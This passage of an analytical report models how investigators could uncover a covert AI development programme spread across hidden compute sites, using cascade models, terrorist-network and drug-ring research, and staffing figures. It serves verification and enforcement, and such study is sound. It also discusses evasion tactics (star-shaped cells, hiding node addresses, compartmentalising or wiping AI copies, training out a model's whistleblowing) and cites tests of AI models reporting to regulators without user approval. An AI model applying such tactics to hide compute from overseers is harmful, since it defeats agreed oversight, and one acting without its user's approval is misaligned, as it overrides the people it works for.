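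The table shows little about linkage, because linkage depends on what investigators learned from each find. A model shows the effect of linkage more clearly.

### A model of discovery

Suppose a programme has 10 sites, and investigators have a 5% chance each year of finding any one of them without help from the others. Then:

chance of at least one find in a year = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 40%

Over five years, the chance of losing at least one site rises to 92%, so a programme of this kind should expect it to happen. The further damage depends on how likely a discovered site is to expose the others. If it has a chance c of exposing each of the other nine, it exposes 9 × c more on average, and each of those can expose others in turn. The table covers the whole chain of exposures that starts with one discovery.

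| Linkage between any two sites (c) | Further sites exposed directly by the first find | Chance that the first find leads nowhere | Total sites exposed, on average | Chance that all ten are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 63% | 1.7 | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 39% | 3.0 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 13% | 6.8 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 4% | 9.1 | 65% |

The second column gives R, and the threshold is one, as it was for the distributed training networks. If R is 0.45, the second round of finds adds only about 0.2 sites and the chain dies out. If R is 2.7, each round is larger than the last until investigators run out of sites to find.

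In a small programme the change is gradual. When R is 0.9, the formula 1 ÷ (1 − R), which suits a network of hundreds of nodes, predicts ten exposed sites. In a programme with only ten sites, the average number exposed is 3.0, because many leads point to sites that investigators have already found.

Poor separation can make a divided programme worse off than a concentrated one. At a linkage of 0.3, the programme has at least a 26% chance each year of losing all ten sites (40% × 65%). A programme with a single site and the same 5% risk of discovery would be about a fifth as likely to lose everything. In practice a single site would be larger and easier to spot, so the real gap is probably smaller.

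Adding sites also lowers the linkage a programme can tolerate. R reaches one when c equals 1 ÷ (number of sites − 1), which is 11% for ten sites, 3% for the 34-node training network Rahman modelled and 0.16% for the network of 625. This gives operators a reason to prefer fewer nodes with faster connections. By Rahman's estimates, 16 nodes with connections of one gigabit per second could do the same work as the 34 and tolerate a linkage of almost 7%. Two nodes in a huge network may be less closely linked than two sites in a small one, which would help the operators.

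*Optimizing topological cascade resilience based on the structure of terrorist networks* (Gutfraind, 2009) applied the same kind of model to people. In the model, each captured member exposed each of his contacts with a set probability. The networks behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Madrid bombings of 2004 scored well on a combined measure of resilience and efficiency while that probability was below about 0.2, but their scores fell rapidly above it. Members of the 2001 network had 4.9 contacts each on average, so at 0.2 one capture leads to roughly one more.

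The best design in Gutfraind's tests was a set of star-shaped cells. Members of each cell know only a central contact, who can stop exposure from spreading by staying silent. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) summarises calculations that favour a star when police can intercept messages, but rings and cells when well-connected members attract more attention. If the ten sites formed a star with a linkage of 0.3, discovering an outer site would expose an average of two sites in total, compared with nine in the table.

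A distributed training run may not get the full benefit. If its hub is a server that holds the address of every node, seizing the hub exposes them all, and the average rises from 2.0 to 3.7. Operators could route the traffic through other machines to hide the addresses, but no published run has tested how well this would work against investigators.

### Shared suppliers and staff

The model assumes that each link between two sites holds or breaks independently of the others, which is not true if the sites share a supplier. Suppose that one dealer sold chips to all ten sites, and that a find has a 5% chance of leading investigators to the dealer's records. The first find still exposes 0.45 further sites on average, as in the first row of the table. But it now has a 95% chance of exposing no other sites and a 5% chance of exposing all of them, so an R below one no longer protects the operators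 from losing the entire programme.

The same problem affects the first discovery. If all ten sites have the same unusual cooling system, investigators may miss every one of them for years and then find them together. In the extreme case, the yearly chance of any discovery is 5% instead of 40%, but one discovery exposes all ten sites. Such a programme would go undiscovered for a long time before it collapsed, so its past survival would be weak evidence of its safety.

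Staff who move between sites create a similar risk. An engineer who has installed networks at six sites can identify all six, so an investigator who looks only at the average number of links per employee would underestimate how much that engineer's arrest could reveal.

Both numbers would also change after the first raid. Operators may cut contact between sites, as members of the Italian drug ring did, or they may hurriedly move equipment and expose more of it. No data exist on how an AI programme would react, so the 5% and 30% used here are illustrative figures rather than estimates.

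### Where an AI programme differs from a human conspiracy

Most of the comparison between AI programmes and human conspiracies is inference, because only the human conspiracies have a historical record. The model still helps to separate the differences between them. Power use and cooling equipment mainly raise the chance that investigators find each site, while people, suppliers and records mainly raise the linkage between sites.

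Traffickers who never talk to the police may last indefinitely, since they need little equipment that an outsider could recognise. An AI site has to draw power and get rid of heat day and night, even if its staff are perfectly loyal. Grimes's formula for the survival of secrets counts only leaks by insiders, so it would overstate the safety of any large AI site. However, detecting one site through its electricity use does not reveal the location of the next, as questioning an arrested courier can.

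Traffickers replace couriers easily. In the simulations from *Growth and Containment of a Hierarchical Criminal Network* (2015), the faster a drug syndicate recruited, the less likely police were to eradicate it. The police either caught its leader early or never did. An AI programme cannot replace lost chips nearly as fast. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, and that this will probably remain true for some years. A state that has stockpiled chips is in a better position, but each loss shrinks the stock unless it can buy or make more.

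Knowledge, by contrast, is easier for an AI programme to recover than for a human conspiracy. If police arrest the only person in a drug network who can tamper with an electricity supply, the network loses that skill. An AI programme with a backup of its model's weights regains everything the model can do as soon as it has machines to run it on. The more of the research the model can do, the more of the programme's expertise would be recovered this way. A backup does not restore the engineers' practical experience of running large clusters or their contacts among suppliers.

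Copying also leaves evidence. Finding the same unpublished weights at two sites would link them much more strongly than finding the same phone number on two traffickers, because separate training runs would not produce identical files. Encryption could hide the match while the machines were off, but the model has to be decrypted to run, so a surprise raid on a working site could still recover the weights.

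Chip scarcity hinders early research least, so raids on large sites would interrupt training far more than research. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Clusters that small are effectively undetectable. A programme that lost its large data centre could keep looking for better methods in an office, although many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one.

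Investigators can use arrest to put pressure on people, but not on machines. The philosopher Charles Pigden, as quoted in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members lose little by defecting and gain a lot. Arrest makes defecting more attractive on both counts, because staying silent now means prison. Investigators cannot offer a server a deal, but if they seize it before anyone wipes the disks, they can read its logs at leisure, whereas an arrested trafficker may lie or refuse to speak.

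Trust probably matters less to an AI programme than to a drug market. In the Hansa operation, the Dutch police damaged online drug markets by making strangers afraid to deal with one another, but colleagues in one laboratory already know who they work for. The programme is more exposed where it has to deal with outsiders. A police officer posing as a chip dealer or data centre landlord could have a similar effect, because after one such sting the programme would have to suspect every new supplier.

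### State and company programmes

Scher distinguishes covert state projects from established companies and from rogue academics with few resources. Rogue academics might hide well but would progress slowly unless they found an entirely new method. The difference between states and companies matters more here because it determines what can happen after a single site is discovered.

A company is subject to a country's legal system. Police can search its offices, question its staff and follow its payments, so one exposed site can lead directly to the people who paid for the others. Scher and Thiergart expect covert AI projects to leave a substantial financial trail. Rahman thinks that in a market economy the authorities would easily notice a private buyer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on AI chips. Most companies also keep one payroll and one set of accounts, which makes secrecy harder.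 The linkage between a company's sites is therefore probably high, even if the sites exchange no data.

Companies also have more to lose by continuing. Scher informally guesses that if an international agreement made frontier AI research a crime, total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. That assumes credible enforcement, which companies are more likely to face than governments.

Besides telling its police and power companies to look away, a state can stop its own people from talking to outsiders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a government might block or alter whistleblowers' messages, and that ordinary secure software does not protect someone whose computer is compromised or who works in view of a camera. It suggests that employees visit inspectors in person in a secure building, and that every visit last the same length of time so that nobody can tell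 who talked. This could work well at a declared laboratory, but the staff of a hidden site would not be on the list of visitors unless they also had a declared job.

A state can protect a programme only within its own borders, but the programme also needs chips, experts and rented data centres from abroad. These bring it within reach of other countries' police, who have already arrested people for supplying Chinese buyers. A foreign government can also offer defectors money and asylum, which gives them more reason to leave even if the penalties at home remain severe. Investigators working against a state may therefore learn more from its suppliers abroad than from any site they can see but not enter.

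Some programmes would fall between the two types. A company that operates with its government's approval might have the same protection while the approval lasts. If discovery embarrassed the government during negotiations, it could disown the company and allow a prosecution, which would be harder to do with a ministry's own laboratory.

The discovery of one site would probably end a company's programme even if its other sites stayed hidden, because the law can reach the company's owners. If a state ran the programme, discovery would more likely start a dispute over access. The nuclear cases support the prediction about states, but the prediction about companies has not been tested on one running a secret AI project.

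### AI workers and the number of people who know

Scher observes that once AI is good enough at AI research, a programme needs only compute, and that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. Watching the few thousand people with the right skills would then reveal less, because a programme might not employ any of them.

But people still have to build the site and keep it running. According to Fortune (2026), thousands of people may work for months on a large data centre, while a typical one supports fewer than 200 local jobs once it is open. Quartz (2026) gives figures for some of the largest American projects. About 5,000 people are building Meta's data centre in Louisiana, which should need about 500 permanent staff. In Abilene, Texas, the construction crew peaked at 4,000, and the developer has promised only 57 permanent jobs, though the real number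 will probably be in the low hundreds.

The remaining staff include engineers, mechanics, cooling technicians and guards, who cover the site around the clock. About half of data centre operators told the Uptime Institute in 2024 that they had trouble finding qualified candidates. A secret site would have to recruit from the same limited supply of workers and persuade them to leave their usual lives for a job they could not describe.

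Replacing human researchers with AI could reduce the risk of a leak, by an amount that depends on how many other people know about the site. As a rough example, suppose that a medium-sized secret site needs 1,000 builders, 200 operating staff and 100 researchers. Replacing all the researchers with AI cuts the number of people who know about the site from 1,300 to 1,200, or by about 8%. If the programme moves into an existing factory that needs little building work, the number falls from 300 to 200, or by a third. If everyone is equally likely to talk and the risk of a leak is small, the risk falls by about the same proportion as the number of people.

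Turnover would make the builders' share even larger, because people who leave a site still know where it is. Quartz reports that construction workforces in boomtowns in the western United States have turned over once or twice a year. A state could house its workers behind a fence, but *Verification methods for international AI agreements* also counts contractors and local residents as potential whistleblowers.

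Replacing human researchers with AI would reduce the linkage between sites by more than it reduced the number of people who could report something, because some staff know much more than others. A senior researcher probably knows what the programme is for, how far it has got and where the other sites are. An electrician knows the address of one building and may believe it is a bank's data centre. Under a treaty that bans undeclared clusters, however, that address may be all inspectors need to begin an investigation.

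Koopmanschap and Barten note that small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. An AI system could manage the software of a whole training network remotely, while contractors who knew nothing of its purpose installed the machines. But hundreds of nodes would need hundreds of installations, which would restore some of the risk of informants.

AI workers might also report wrongdoing themselves. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe tests of how often AI models tried to send information to regulators, the media or a company's own compliance staff without their user's approval. They argue that this ability needs rules, authorised channels and checks against false reports, but note that an AI system's developer can monitor and modify its internal workings. A covert programme that trained its own model could try to remove the behaviour, and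 could keep the machines off the internet in case that failed. A programme that had stolen a model or bought access to one would know less about how the model would behave.

AI workers could become a weakness in a raid, because investigators who capture a working copy and its files can question it thousands of times and compare the answers. If that copy had been coordinating several sites, its files might list them. Careful operators would give each copy only the information it needed, as spy agencies do with people, though this would make the work somewhat less efficient. They could also wipe a copy within minutes of an alarm, but they could not erase a cooling technician's memory.
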